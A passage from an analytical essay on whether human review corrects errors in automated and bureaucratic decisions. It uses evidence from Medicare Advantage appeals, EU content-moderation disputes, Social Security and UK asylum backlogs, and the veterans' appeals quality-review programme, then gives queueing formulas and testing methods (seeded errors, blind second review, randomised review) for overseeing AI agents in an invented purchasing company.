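Few people appeal in any of these systems, and Medicare Advantage is the only one where most of those who appeal win. Insurers there denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. If they overturned only real mistakes and no other denials were wrong, about 9% of the denials were wrong. If the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure is 81%, or 3.3 million. The appeals data are consistent with both estimates. Checking a few hundred unappealed denials at random would reveal more about the error rate than another million appeals.

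Many of the overturned denials may have been paperwork problems. KFF notes that the first request might have lacked the required documents. The insurer Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials, and it seems unlikely that its staff misjudged the medicine that often. If missing documents are the reason, asking for them before denying the request would avoid the appeal and the patient's wait.

The low appeal rate for bills also needs careful interpretation. Many of the denials gave the patient nothing worth appealing. A quarter of the denial reasons for in-network bills were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5% were about medical necessity. But some patients also don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent expert, and 51% were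 unsure.

According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The 67% isn't comparable with the earlier 81% because it leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

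When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. HealthCare.gov customers have to request that review. In 2024, only about 4% of those who lost a first appeal over a denied bill did so, though not every type of claim qualifies. The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review leads Medicare Advantage plans to look harder at their denials on the first appeal. This could plausibly explain their higher reversal rate, but they also cover different patients and services.

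None of these figures separates decisions by AI from decisions by people. KFF thinks the typical response time of about a day partly reflects AI and electronic systems. Since January 2026, traditional Medicare has also been testing AI for prior authorisation of selected services in six states. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from doctors and patients that the trial has been "horrendous" and full of red tape, but these complaints don't establish an error rate. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using AI, which would help separate AI decisions from human ones.

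### Content removals in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest a platform's decision about their posts or accounts, first with the platform and then with an independent body outside the courts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30%. Software makes many of these decisions, so the appeals are closely comparable to human review of AI decisions.

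In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own reports, Maynard found a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but I would give it less weight.

 

YouTube also reported suspending users about 1.5 million times for clearly unfounded complaints, over 90% of the total for all platforms. If its users do file far more unfounded complaints, its reversal rate would be low even if its first decisions were no better than other platforms'. YouTube might equally be too reluctant to reverse its own decisions, and the reversal rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

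Maynard counted only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, compared with 52% in the Commission's figures for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. People who go this far probably have stronger cases than most, so neither percentage applies to ordinary removals.

Outside reviewers also can't recognise an error without seeing the evidence. Courthouse News reported that YouTube gave one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, none of the disputed content, so its reviewers had to rely on links from users. Those links are little help when YouTube has deleted the video. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data.

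The European system is less one-sided than most because a person who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026. According to Courthouse News, it found that platforms had repeatedly left hateful posts up and deleted legitimate ones. Appeals by people who report posts work for hateful content because it offends people who see it, but an investment scam draws no reports until the viewers who believe it lose their money.

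### Reaching both kinds of error

An organisation can copy the European approach wherever a wrong approval harms someone identifiable. In the purchasing company, a department whose order the software blocks will complain the same day, but nobody complains about 5,000 unnecessary monitors until they arrive. Reviewers who hear complaints only about blocked orders will learn to approve. The company could send budget holders a daily list of what the agents have bought from their budgets, with a button to dispute any item while the supplier still accepts cancellations. Budget holders would then have the knowledge and the motive that Shavell's argument requires.

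When no one is visibly harmed by wrong approvals, the organisation has to look for them itself. The invented agency's random check corrected only 30, but a targeted check can correct more. If software can pick out the riskiest tenth of the agency's approvals, and that tenth contains 40% of the wrong ones, reviewers who check all 2,000 will correct 240 errors, or about one for every eight reviews. That is slightly more than the number of wrong refusals corrected through appeals.

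Review should also catch wrong denials that nobody appeals. Making appeals automatic, as Medicare Advantage does after the first appeal, removes the step at which most cases drop out, but reviewers then have to spend time on every case. An agency without enough reviewer time to do this for all denials can do it for those where the applicant stands to lose most or where the model was least certain.

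AI also allows a cheaper remedy that human agencies rarely have. Two disability examiners who make the same mistake usually make it for different reasons, but a model that misreads a form does so every time. Suppose one such fault causes 100 of the agency's 1,000 wrong denials. Appeals alone would correct about 22 of them. If the agency searches its records for the same form after the first few reversals, it can find the other 78, including those of people who never knew they had grounds to appeal. The search can also find wrong approvals if it includes claims that the fault helped.

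## How to clear a backlog without passing errors on

A review queue can grow by hundreds of cases in a day during a long surge, a shortage of reviewers, or a search for every case that a fault has affected. If a late review is still useful, those cases stay in the queue until someone decides them.

Suppose the purchasing company's agents also draft supplier contracts, which can wait for days. They draft 200 each working day, and the reviewers can finish 220. The company wants contracts to wait no more than a day, so 220 can be in line. If 1,320 are waiting, the backlog is 1,100. Only the team's spare capacity reduces it, so the time to clear a backlog of $B$ cases is

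$$T = \frac{B}{c\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1{,}100}{220-200} = 55\ \text{working days}$$

If the agents draft 210 contracts a day, clearing the backlog takes 110 days. At 220 a day, which is 100% utilisation, the backlog never clears. If they draft 200 a day, adding 10% more reviewing capacity raises the spare capacity from 20 contracts a day to 42 and cuts the time to 26 days.

The formula covers only one queue. Some cases that leave it return as appeals, disputes or repairs, so a team that hurries to clear its own queue can lengthen the next one.

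### Social Security's backlog moves up a stage

The Social Security Administration plans to cut the number of pending initial claims for disability benefits by almost a third in two years, according to its *FY 2027 President's Budget*, published in April 2026. It expects the queue for hearings before a judge to grow by a quarter in the first of those years.

| Pending at the end of the fiscal year | 2025 | 2026, expected | 2027, planned |
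|---|---|---|---|
| First claims | 885,000 | 815,000 | 600,000 |
| Reconsiderations | 370,000 | 309,000 | 240,000 |
| Hearings | 281,000 | 349,000 | 323,000 |

The agency expects to receive 495,000 hearing requests in 2026 and complete 425,000 cases. One likely reason for the gap is that state offices, which handle the stage before a hearing, are due to finish 107,000 more reconsiderations than in 2025. Most of those will be denials, and the agency expects 81,000 more hearing requests. In both years, hearing requests equal roughly 70% of completed reconsiderations. At that ratio, hearing offices that complete 425,000 cases a year can keep up with about 610,000 reconsiderations, but the plan is for 712,000.

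The number of pending cases is also a poor measure of the work left. Across the three stages, it falls by 63,000 in 2026. But the agency expects one person to decide 312 cases a year in the state offices and only 100 in the hearing offices. At those rates, the work waiting at the first two stages falls by about 420 person-years, while the work waiting for hearings grows by about 680. The rates average very different kinds of cases, so this estimate is rough, but the total work waiting probably grows.

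The faster first stages still help people whose cases end there, including those who win at reconsideration, but claimants who need a judge gain little until the judges clear their own backlog.

Dividing the number of pending cases by the completion rate, following Little's law, gives a rough check on the reported waits. With 281,000 hearings pending and 395,000 completed in 2025, the wait should be about 260 days, and the agency reports 285. The law assumes a steady queue, but waits had fallen by nearly 60 days since 2024, so many of the hearings decided in 2025 had probably entered the queue when waits were longer. For first claims, the same calculation gives 137 days against a reported 226. That gap is too wide to explain the same way. The pending count probably covers only cases at the state offices, while the reported time also includes earlier steps.

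The planned wait for 2027 is 240 days, about the time it would take to complete 349,000 pending hearings at a rate of 534,000 a year. Meeting that target therefore depends on completing 26% more hearings than in 2026. If completions stayed at 425,000, about 432,000 hearings would be pending by the end of 2027, more than a year's work.

Most of the increase has to come from output per person, which the agency expects to rise by 46% in its hearing offices in two years. Either better drafting software or less careful reading could produce that rise, and readers can't tell which from the budget's performance table because it has no measure of accuracy for disability decisions. *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Ortis, 2026), a letter from the agency's head of disability adjudication, reports that judges complete nearly 20% more cases a day and examiners 13%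 more a week, but it doesn't give an error rate either.

Later figures suggest that the hearings queue is growing as forecast, or faster. Social Security News' *New Caseload Analysis Report* (2026), a blog post on the agency's data up to March 2026, reports that requests far exceeded completions despite heavy overtime. An anonymous commenter put pending hearings at 351,000, already more than the forecast for September, but this figure needs checking against the agency's own report.

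### Faster immigration appeals and unrelated civil cases

In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. A shortened procedure let one Board member affirm a decision without writing an opinion, and a month later the Board extended it to all asylum and deportation appeals. The Board's output doubled almost at once. More of its decisions upheld deportation, over half gave no reasons, and a larger share of the people who lost went on to the federal appeals courts.

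Two of those courts received most of the cases. From 2001 to 2005, yearly appeals from federal agencies, nearly all of them about immigration, rose from 237 to 2,784 in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and from 1,054 to 6,870 in the Ninth, which covers California (Newman, 2017, *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*).

Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used this surge to test whether overloaded judges overturn fewer decisions. The study compared civil appeals in the overloaded courts with those in other regions, which received few of the extra cases. Civil appeals, such as contract and copyright disputes, come from the ordinary trial courts and had nothing to do with the Board. Comparing immigration appeals before and after 2002 would have proved little, because the Board's new procedure had changed the cases themselves.

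Three years into the surge, the reversal rate for civil decisions had fallen by about four percentage points in both courts that took the extra cases, from averages of roughly 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. In other courts it stayed fairly flat. An earlier episode in the Second Circuit fits the same explanation. Between 1996 and 1998, five of its thirteen seats fell vacant and the reversal rate dropped. It recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats.

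Newman, a judge of the Second Circuit, was responding to a later article in which Shay Lavie put the court's decline at only 1.3 points and called it a loss of quality. Newman objects that a slightly different mix of cases could explain so small a change, and that many reversals take less time to write than affirmances. Many filings also never reach a panel of judges. By Newman's count, panels considered only 16% more cases in the 2004 term than in the 2000 term, a much smaller increase than the rise in filings.

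These points weaken the claim that rushed judges avoided writing reversals. They weaken Huang's larger estimate less, because a changing mix of cases would have to explain the fall in two courts, its absence elsewhere, and the earlier drop and recovery. The Ninth Circuit's part is less certain. *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, from the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, reports that Lavie concluded the court had absorbed the surge by changing its procedures.

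Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reproduced Huang's estimates from the same data but could not find the effect in a different database of opinions, which Howell attributes to the quality of that database. Howell also tested the reverse case, in which state legislatures add judges to appeals courts. Each extra judge was associated with a rise in reversals of 0.5 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from −0.3 to +1.3, so the result is inconclusive.

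Huang's result is therefore moderately good evidence that overload makes reviewers change fewer decisions. It can't show how many of the missing reversals were needed, and Huang allows that a court with less time may be right to defer more. In an AI queue, if the people who check contracts also check purchase orders, a drive to clear contracts could make them check orders less carefully too. Appeals judges spend far longer on a case than these reviewers do and write reasons, so the four-point change in their reversals is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an AI queue.

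### The British asylum drive

At the end of 2022, 132,182 asylum applications in the UK were waiting for a first decision, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog*. That December, the government promised to clear the older ones within a year. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) records that the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022.

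The UK Home Office cleared its asylum backlog partly by hiring over 800 decision-makers in about nine months and limiting interviews to two hours. The UK's chief inspector of borders found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that the recruitment campaigns had not tested candidates for the skills the job needed. The Home Office scores a random sample of decisions and aims for 75% to be satisfactory.

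| Decisions made | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome probably correct | Outcome probably wrong, or another grave failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The inspectors calculated these figures. The Home Office's own figure for the last period is 62%, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile it with theirs. Between July 2019 and December 2020, the department had met the target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. Quality was therefore much lower during the drive than three years before, though part of the decline may have come before the drive began.

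By the department's own scoring, the most common fault was a correct decision that was badly supported. Other evidence suggests the 6–7% figure is too low. When the department's senior caseworkers sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum in 2025, they found 37 lacked enough evidence. This was a single small sample, but it covers errors in grants, which appeals by refused applicants can't reveal.

Refusals did go on to appeal. From the end of 2022 to October 2025, the queue for first decisions shrank by about 74,000 cases, to roughly 58,500. The appeals queue grew by about the same number, from 6,319 in June 2022 (Home Office, *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*, 2026) to 80,333 at the end of 2025 (Welsh Refugee Council, *Asylum in the UK*). By March 2026 it had reached 87,450. The legal information service EIN reports that an appeal takes about 60 weeks.

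Speed explains only some of the appeals. The share of applicants who succeeded at the first decision fell from 76% in 2022 to about 41% in 2025. The Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice* reports 80,264 refusals among 135,151 first decisions in 2025. At the 2022 rate, there would have been about 32,000. The National Audit Office reports that 68% of refused applicants appealed in 2024–25. At that rate, the 2025 refusals would lead to about 55,000 appeals, about 33,000 of them due to the higher refusal rate. Changes in who applies, in policy and in conditions abroad all affect the refusal rate, so it does not measure careless work.

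The outcome of the appeals, 39.5% of which succeeded in 2025, is not clear evidence of errors from the drive either, because frequent reversals long predate it. According to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026), appeals and reconsideration raised the share granted by 8 to 29 percentage points for every year of claims from 2007 to 2022. More direct evidence comes from a Home Office unit that rechecks some refusals before the hearing. It attributed 74% of the refusals it withdrew in 2024 to an incorrect or partly flawed decision.

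The time limit on interviews may have saved less time than it seemed to. When interviews had no limit, 2.1% of applicants needed a second one, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. Some of these second interviews were planned continuations of ones that had run out of time, and the Home Office says it has allowed longer interviews since November 2024. But inspectors also found officials asking applicants to keep their answers short and then failing to explore important facts.

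The people who made the first decisions seldom learned what became of those decisions. After the Home Office changed computer systems, it could not send appeal results back to its decision units. The American surge did at least produce some feedback. *After the Flood* (Caplow, 2012) describes how federal judges who read so many immigration files increasingly criticised the work behind them, and how the publicity forced some reforms.

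### Remedies for an AI queue

The company with 1,100 contracts too many has more options than the Home Office did.

| Change | Time to clear | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 days | Delay |
| 10% more reviewers | 26 days | Pay and training |
| Reviews 10% shorter | 25 days | More missed errors in every type of contract |
| One group decision settles 300 waiting contracts | 40 days | One mistake can affect all 300 |
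| Higher threshold, so 20 fewer a day need review | 28 days | Errors in the contracts that skip review |
| Agents draft 20 fewer a day | 28 days | Contracts start later |
| Agents pause | 5 days | No new contracts for a week |

Hiring more reviewers is the right answer to a permanent shortage, but new recruits usually come too late to fix a temporary one. Managers told the National Audit Office that new asylum caseworkers take seven months to become fully effective, and Tuckett found that they typically leave after about eleven. If a recruit's output rises steadily over the first seven months, eleven months of pay buys about seven and a half months of fully effective work, less the time colleagues spend on training. Overtime or experienced staff from another team would help sooner.

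*Shorter reviews* look free on the day. Cutting each review from 30 minutes to 27 saves time only if

$$\Delta r > \Delta p \times R$$

where $\Delta r$ is the time saved per contract, $\Delta p$ the increase in the chance that an error escapes, and $R$ the time needed to repair it. If a repair takes the same reviewers five hours, one more escaped error per hundred contracts cancels the whole saving. If the legal department does the repairs, the reviewers' backlog still clears in 25 days and the legal department acquires one. Because the manager of the first queue sees only the benefit, this remedy is the easiest to choose and should come last.

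*Group decisions* suit AI well, since a model tends to treat similar cases the same way. If 400 waiting contracts use the same template, a reviewer can check 100 at random and approve the other 300 together. Even if all 100 are sound, up to about 3% of the rest, or nine contracts, could still be wrong. In 2005, the Second Circuit began a milder approach, putting asylum cases on a separate calendar without oral argument. Any judge on the panel could remove a case from that calendar, and judges removed 109 in 2006. The court's pending agency appeals fell from 4,924 at the end of 2004 to 1,594 five years later, while the Ninth Circuit's rose from 6,509 to 7,084. Other differences between the courts may have contributed, and the counts don't measure accuracy.

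A group decision also needs a written reason. Over a tenth of the asylum files that Tuckett's inspectors examined had gone through a streamlined process, and many had no note explaining the decision, which made their quality hard to assess. (The Home Office says it recorded the reasons elsewhere in its system.)

Raising the threshold for review is better than rushing each review, because the company can choose which errors to risk. Rushed reviewers would miss errors in high-risk contracts too. If 20 of the safest contracts skip review each day for 28 days, about 560 go unread. If 2% of those are wrong, about 11 errors escape, and reviewers can check that estimate by reading a random sample.

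### Slowing or pausing the AI

A benefits agency can't reduce its incoming claims this way, because the law requires it to accept them however long the queue is. Huang notes that federal appeals courts must also act on every appeal, even if only to dismiss it as late.

Britain's Home Office built up another backlog when it stopped deciding cases. From July 2023, a new law in effect halted decisions on asylum claims from people who had arrived illegally since that March. Claims kept coming during the year before decisions resumed.

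An AI agent creates the cases that people review, so pausing it stops new cases from arriving while reviewers work through the backlog. But the bank's customers would keep sending money if it switched off its fraud model, and a lender's applicants would keep applying. During such a pause, people would have to make the first decisions themselves, applicants would have to wait, or transfers would go through unchecked.

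Even with agents, a pause doesn't add reviewing capacity. During the five days it takes to clear the backlog, the agents would have drafted 1,000 contracts. If the company still needs those, the agents have to draft them later on top of the usual 200 a day, and the reviewers can review only 20 extra a day. Working through them takes another 50 days, for a total of 55, the same as before. If the agents instead filed all 1,000 on the morning they restarted, the backlog would return that day.

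Pausing the agents makes work wait before it is drafted instead of in the review queue. An undrafted contract has no errors and can't go out of date, and the company can cancel it without wasting a review. The gain is larger for purchase orders, because the supplier's deadline doesn't start running until the agent asks for a quote. Reviewers also have less reason to rush. If the agents are faulty, the pause stops them from making more mistakes.

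If reviewers see only a fifth of what the agents do, pausing everything to clear the backlog also halts the four fifths that never needed review. The company should therefore slow only the kind of work that is overloading the queue, starting with whatever can be delayed with the least harm. A pause can also be dangerous, for example if it leaves a database half moved or a payment half made, so agents need safe stopping points.

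### What should trigger a slowdown

The trigger should be the newest case's expected wait, which is roughly the number of cases waiting divided by the number the team finishes per day. The count alone is a poor trigger, since 500 contracts could take one team two days and another two weeks.

The company also has to act before the wait reaches its limit, because slowing the agents takes time. If $d$ is the longest acceptable wait, $s$ the time needed to slow the agents, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the fastest they can work, the slowdown should begin when the line reaches

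$$Q^* = c\mu d - s(\lambda_{\max} - c\mu)$$

Suppose each contract must be reviewed within five days, reviewers finish 220 contracts a day, and agents can draft 400. Reviewers can clear 1,100 contracts in five days, but the queue grows by 180 a day when the agents run at full speed. If a manager needs a day to respond, the company should slow the agents when the queue reaches 920 contracts (1,100 − 180). It should return them to full speed only when the queue is much shorter, such as 440 contracts, so that they don't keep switching on and off.

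A manager has no time to step in when purchase orders back up. Seven reviewers finish fourteen orders in ten minutes, so the software has to act by itself. If it slows the agents whenever seven orders are waiting, Erlang C implies that they will be slowed about 3% of the time at the usual sixty orders an hour, which seems acceptable. A burst could still add fourteen orders at once, so the software should also cap how many orders agents can have waiting.

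Agents can go wrong even while the queue is short, so a rise in errors should be a separate reason to slow them down. If the company's random check of unread orders shows that the share with errors has doubled from 3% to 6%, the agents should slow down even if the reviewers are idle. The share of cases that reviewers change is a poor substitute for this check. In the courts that Huang studied, that share fell as the load rose, so a manager who took a low rate as reassurance would speed the agents up when reviewers were most heavily loaded. If reviewers normally change 10% of contracts but change only 6% during a clearance drive, the company should keep the agents at the slower rate until someone has rechecked a sample of what the team approved.

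## How to test whether review corrects errors

Rechecking a sample of approvals helps only if reviewers find the errors and someone corrects them. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where expert attorneys checked a random share of the judges' draft decisions for well over a decade.

### The veterans' appeals experiment

The Board set up its quality review programme in 1998. It picked 5 to 10% of drafts at random and sent them to a full-time team of attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce remands by the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which hears appeals against the Board's decisions.

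Chance decided which drafts the team saw, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good to begin with. Any later difference between them would be the effect of review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups in data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded.

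The data were extensive enough to show even a modest effect. If 5% of the drafts went to review, the reviewed group contained about 30,000 drafts. Later figures appear in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They imply that veterans appeal about 8% of decisions and that the court remands about 80% of those at least in part, so roughly 6% of all decisions are remanded. If the share was similar in the study period, chance would move the reviewed group's figure by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, and a fall from 6% to 5% would have been obvious.

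Over the same years, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the quality team had passed as error-free, the court remanded nearly three quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works.

These two figures conflict less than they seem to, because veterans presumably appeal the weaker decisions. If they appeal 8% of the decisions the team passed and the court remands three quarters of those, 6% of the passed decisions come back. If every unappealed decision were sound, 94% would be right, as the Board reported.

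Two other findings make that charitable reading hard to accept. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR opinion piece by two of the researchers, reports that the quality team found defective reasoning one sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites the finding that errors were about as common among unappealed decisions as among all decisions. In any case, selection can't explain the main result, because veterans in both groups could choose whether to appeal.

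### Why expert review changed so little

Ho and his co-authors conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. Each error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board used to defend its performance, so the team had a reason to define errors narrowly. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the quality office and says it wasted talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number". The evidence that the programme had no effect is stronger than the evidence for this account of the motives, which comes from documents and interviews.

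The team and the court may also have been looking for different kinds of error. By 2023 the team counted only errors it considered "undebatable". But about three quarters of the court's reasons for remand were that the Board hadn't explained its findings adequately, and whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable. The Board argues that most remands come from agreements between the parties, without a ruling by a judge, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year outright. A remand for poor explanation doesn't show that the veteran should have won, but court officials told GAO that these agreements generally acknowledge an error or a need for more information.

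Different standards are also a weak defence of the Board's accuracy rate. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* reports that by 2004 the Board had adopted advice to count only errors expected to lead to a reversal or remand, so the rate was supposed to predict what the court would do.

Even a narrow standard should have had some effect. If the team flagged a sixth of the reasoning defects the court would find, and judges corrected all of them, remands would have fallen by about 0.8 percentage points, a drop that should have been detectable in the data. Judges may have ignored some of the memoranda, or corrected one flaw and left another for the court to find.

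The experiment can't settle whether review helped in other ways. Only claimants can appeal to the court, so a corrected wrongful grant wouldn't show up in the remands. The memoranda may also have taught judges to write better decisions, which would have improved both groups equally. ACUS (2021), a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that quality assurance isn't mainly meant to correct individual cases. The Board's programme did aim to reduce remands, though, and the reviewed cases show no progress towards that goal.

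### What the auditors found

GAO's auditors found that the Board didn't know whether its judges corrected the errors that the quality team reported. In the 2022 fiscal year, the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts of the newer type of appeal, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. At that rate, an estimated 1,620 to 2,220 of all 23,529 such decisions had errors, minus however many the judges had corrected, which nobody had recorded.

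The accuracy rate was questionable because one official calculated it without anyone checking the work, and the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined. Curda recommended written procedures for the calculation, a record of whether judges correct errors, a plan for studying the causes of errors and remands, and a study of how consistently judges decide.

The Board has carried out the first two recommendations, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). An official from its budget office now certifies the calculation, and judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error. The Board reports that most say yes, but that doesn't show whether they then make the correction. The other two recommendations were still open in 2025. The Board rejects the study of consistency because it fears for its judges' independence.

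None of these changes tests whether review reduces remands. The Board still chooses drafts at random, so it could repeat that test, but it now checks only about 3,600 a year. One year's data would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so a modest effect would take several years to detect.

A company can test an AI review queue by planting errors in it and showing the same case to several people. It can see the outcome within days, while a veteran's appeal takes years. Its reviewers have no judicial independence to protect. They also have more power than the Board's attorneys, who could only advise, so a reviewer with a working "block" button won't necessarily fail as those memoranda did.

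### Seeded cases

The easiest test is to put cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues suggest using cases such as invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. The purchasing company might plant an order for 5,000 monitors when the request was for 50.

Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If $p$ is the expected detection rate and $m$ the margin of error, the number of seeded errors needed for 95% confidence is

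$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.08^2} \approx 96$$

An 80% detection rate can be estimated to within 8 points with 96 seeded errors. Spread over a week of round-the-clock buying, they make up about 1% of the 10,080 orders in the queue and take eight hours to review. If 5% of orders were wrong, collecting 96 natural errors would mean carefully checking about 1,900 orders.

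Comparing detection rates requires more seeded errors. To have a good chance of distinguishing 80% detection on quiet shifts from 70% on busy ones, the company needs about 290 seeded errors for each type of shift. It can collect these over several weeks, provided it plants them at all hours and not just when a manager has time.

The test should continue after the reviewer decides. Jarmak distinguishes a review that can stop an action from one that only records a rejection while the action remains possible. If a reviewer rejects the order for 5,000 monitors and it still reaches the simulated supplier, the fault is in the software. Seeded orders that reviewers approve also need a reliable block later in the process, so that the company doesn't actually buy the monitors.

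Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Suppose they recognise a share $g$ of the seeded errors and catch all of those, while catching ordinary errors at the true rate $d$. The measured rate is then

$$d_{\text{measured}} = g + (1-g)d$$

If reviewers recognise 30% of the seeds, a measured rate of 80% means a true rate of about 71%. The company can estimate $g$ by occasionally showing reviewers a mix of past seeds and real orders and asking which were tests. It should base new seeds on real orders, change the details and retire each seed after a few uses. Telling reviewers straight away whether they caught a seed would help them learn, but it would also teach them what the seeds look like. Feedback once a week on a group of cases is a reasonable compromise.

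Detection rates must also be interpreted alongside false alarm rates, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every seeded error. Seeding can only test for the kinds of error that somebody thought of.

### A blind second review

To find errors that nobody anticipated, a second person can review a random sample of real cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Ideally, the second reviewer also forms a view before seeing the AI's answer, since that answer could mislead both reviewers in the same way. The sample should include cases that expired and cases that skipped review.

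Agreement between the two is a poor measure of quality when most cases are fine. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 cases out of 100, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but graders who failed cases at random at the same rate would agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.44$$

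on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, and kappa is then undefined.

The same counts also give an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Each person flagged ten cases, and five of those cases were the same. If all the flags are correct, the second person caught five of the ten errors the first person found. If the two also worked independently, each catches about half of all errors, so the sample contains about 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 errors. Together they found 15 and missed about five. The true total is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the other.

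Some cases have no agreed answer. Ho, Marcus and Ray mention two disability judges in the same hearing office, with the same population of claimants, one of whom granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. A second review of either judge's decisions would produce many disagreements without showing who was wrong.

The Board counted only undebatable errors, so disputed cases count as correct in its accuracy rate. A company can report disputed cases separately. If three people recheck 400 orders, agree that 20 are wrong and disagree about another 24, the error rate is between 5% and 11%. A wide range suggests that the company should clarify its purchasing policy before it blames the reviewers or the AI.

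### The same cases with more time

To learn whether reviewers miss errors because they lack time or for some other reason, the company can give one group of reviewers a set of cases under normal load and another group the same cases with no time limit. Assigning reviewers at random keeps the better ones from ending up in one group, and using different people in each group prevents anyone from remembering the answers.

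Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers on past cases by treating the answer reached with enough time and resources as the truth, then checking how much of it reviewers find under load. This measures how much reviewers miss because of pressure, but it can't reveal errors that careful review also misses. Seeded errors can reveal those misses because the correct answers are known from the start.

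On the invented miss curve for the purchasing team, reviewers catch 80% of wrong orders with unlimited time and 62% with five minutes. The 18-point gap comes from limited time, and more reviewers or fewer cases could reduce it. Hiring won't help with the 20% that reviewers miss even with unlimited time. Catching those errors requires better information on the screen or a different check. With 96 seeded errors in each condition, the margin of error on the gap is about 13 points, so the test can show that the gap exists but can't measure it closely.

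For work that passes through several agents, Reid and colleagues suggest a harder exercise. Reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished job, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. A reviewer who can't do this with ample time is unlikely to do it in five minutes.

### Review or no review, at random

A reviewer who catches most seeded errors may still not reduce the harm from real ones, because the correction might fail or the supplier might have caught the mistake anyway. To find out whether review reduces harm, the company has to choose at random which cases get reviewed, as the Board did.

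Suppose the company takes 720 orders that each have an estimated 8% chance of being wrong, which is close to its threshold for review. It sends half to reviewers and lets the other half straight through. If review stops 60% of the errors, 3.2% of the reviewed group will still be wrong, compared with 8% of the unreviewed group. With 360 orders in each group, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The test will let through about 17 wrong orders that review would have stopped.

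Afterwards, people who don't know which group each order was in should check all 720. Counting complaints instead would miss the errors that nobody reports. The company should also keep each order in its original group even if the deadline passes before a reviewer opens it. Leaving those orders out would measure only how well review works when reviewers open orders in time.

Withholding review is easy to justify for cheap, returnable orders, since the company already lets similar ones through unread. It would be wrong to do so for stroke alerts, or for people with a legal right to review. In those cases, the organisation can randomly add a second review, as the Board did, and see whether outcomes improve.

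### What to publish

The table gives five figures that together show whether the purchasing company's review works, with invented results for one week.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Held orders reviewed before the deadline | 92% |
| Held orders that expired and went through by default | 8% |
| Seeded errors caught, by queue length | 74% with fewer than five orders waiting, 51% with five or more, 70% overall |
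| Rejected orders that the software actually stopped | 95% |
| Errors among orders that skipped review | 3% |

The company should also report the detection rate for each hour of the day, along with the number of seeded errors used to calculate it. If it promises a margin of error of 8 points for each of three shifts, it needs about 290 seeded errors in total.

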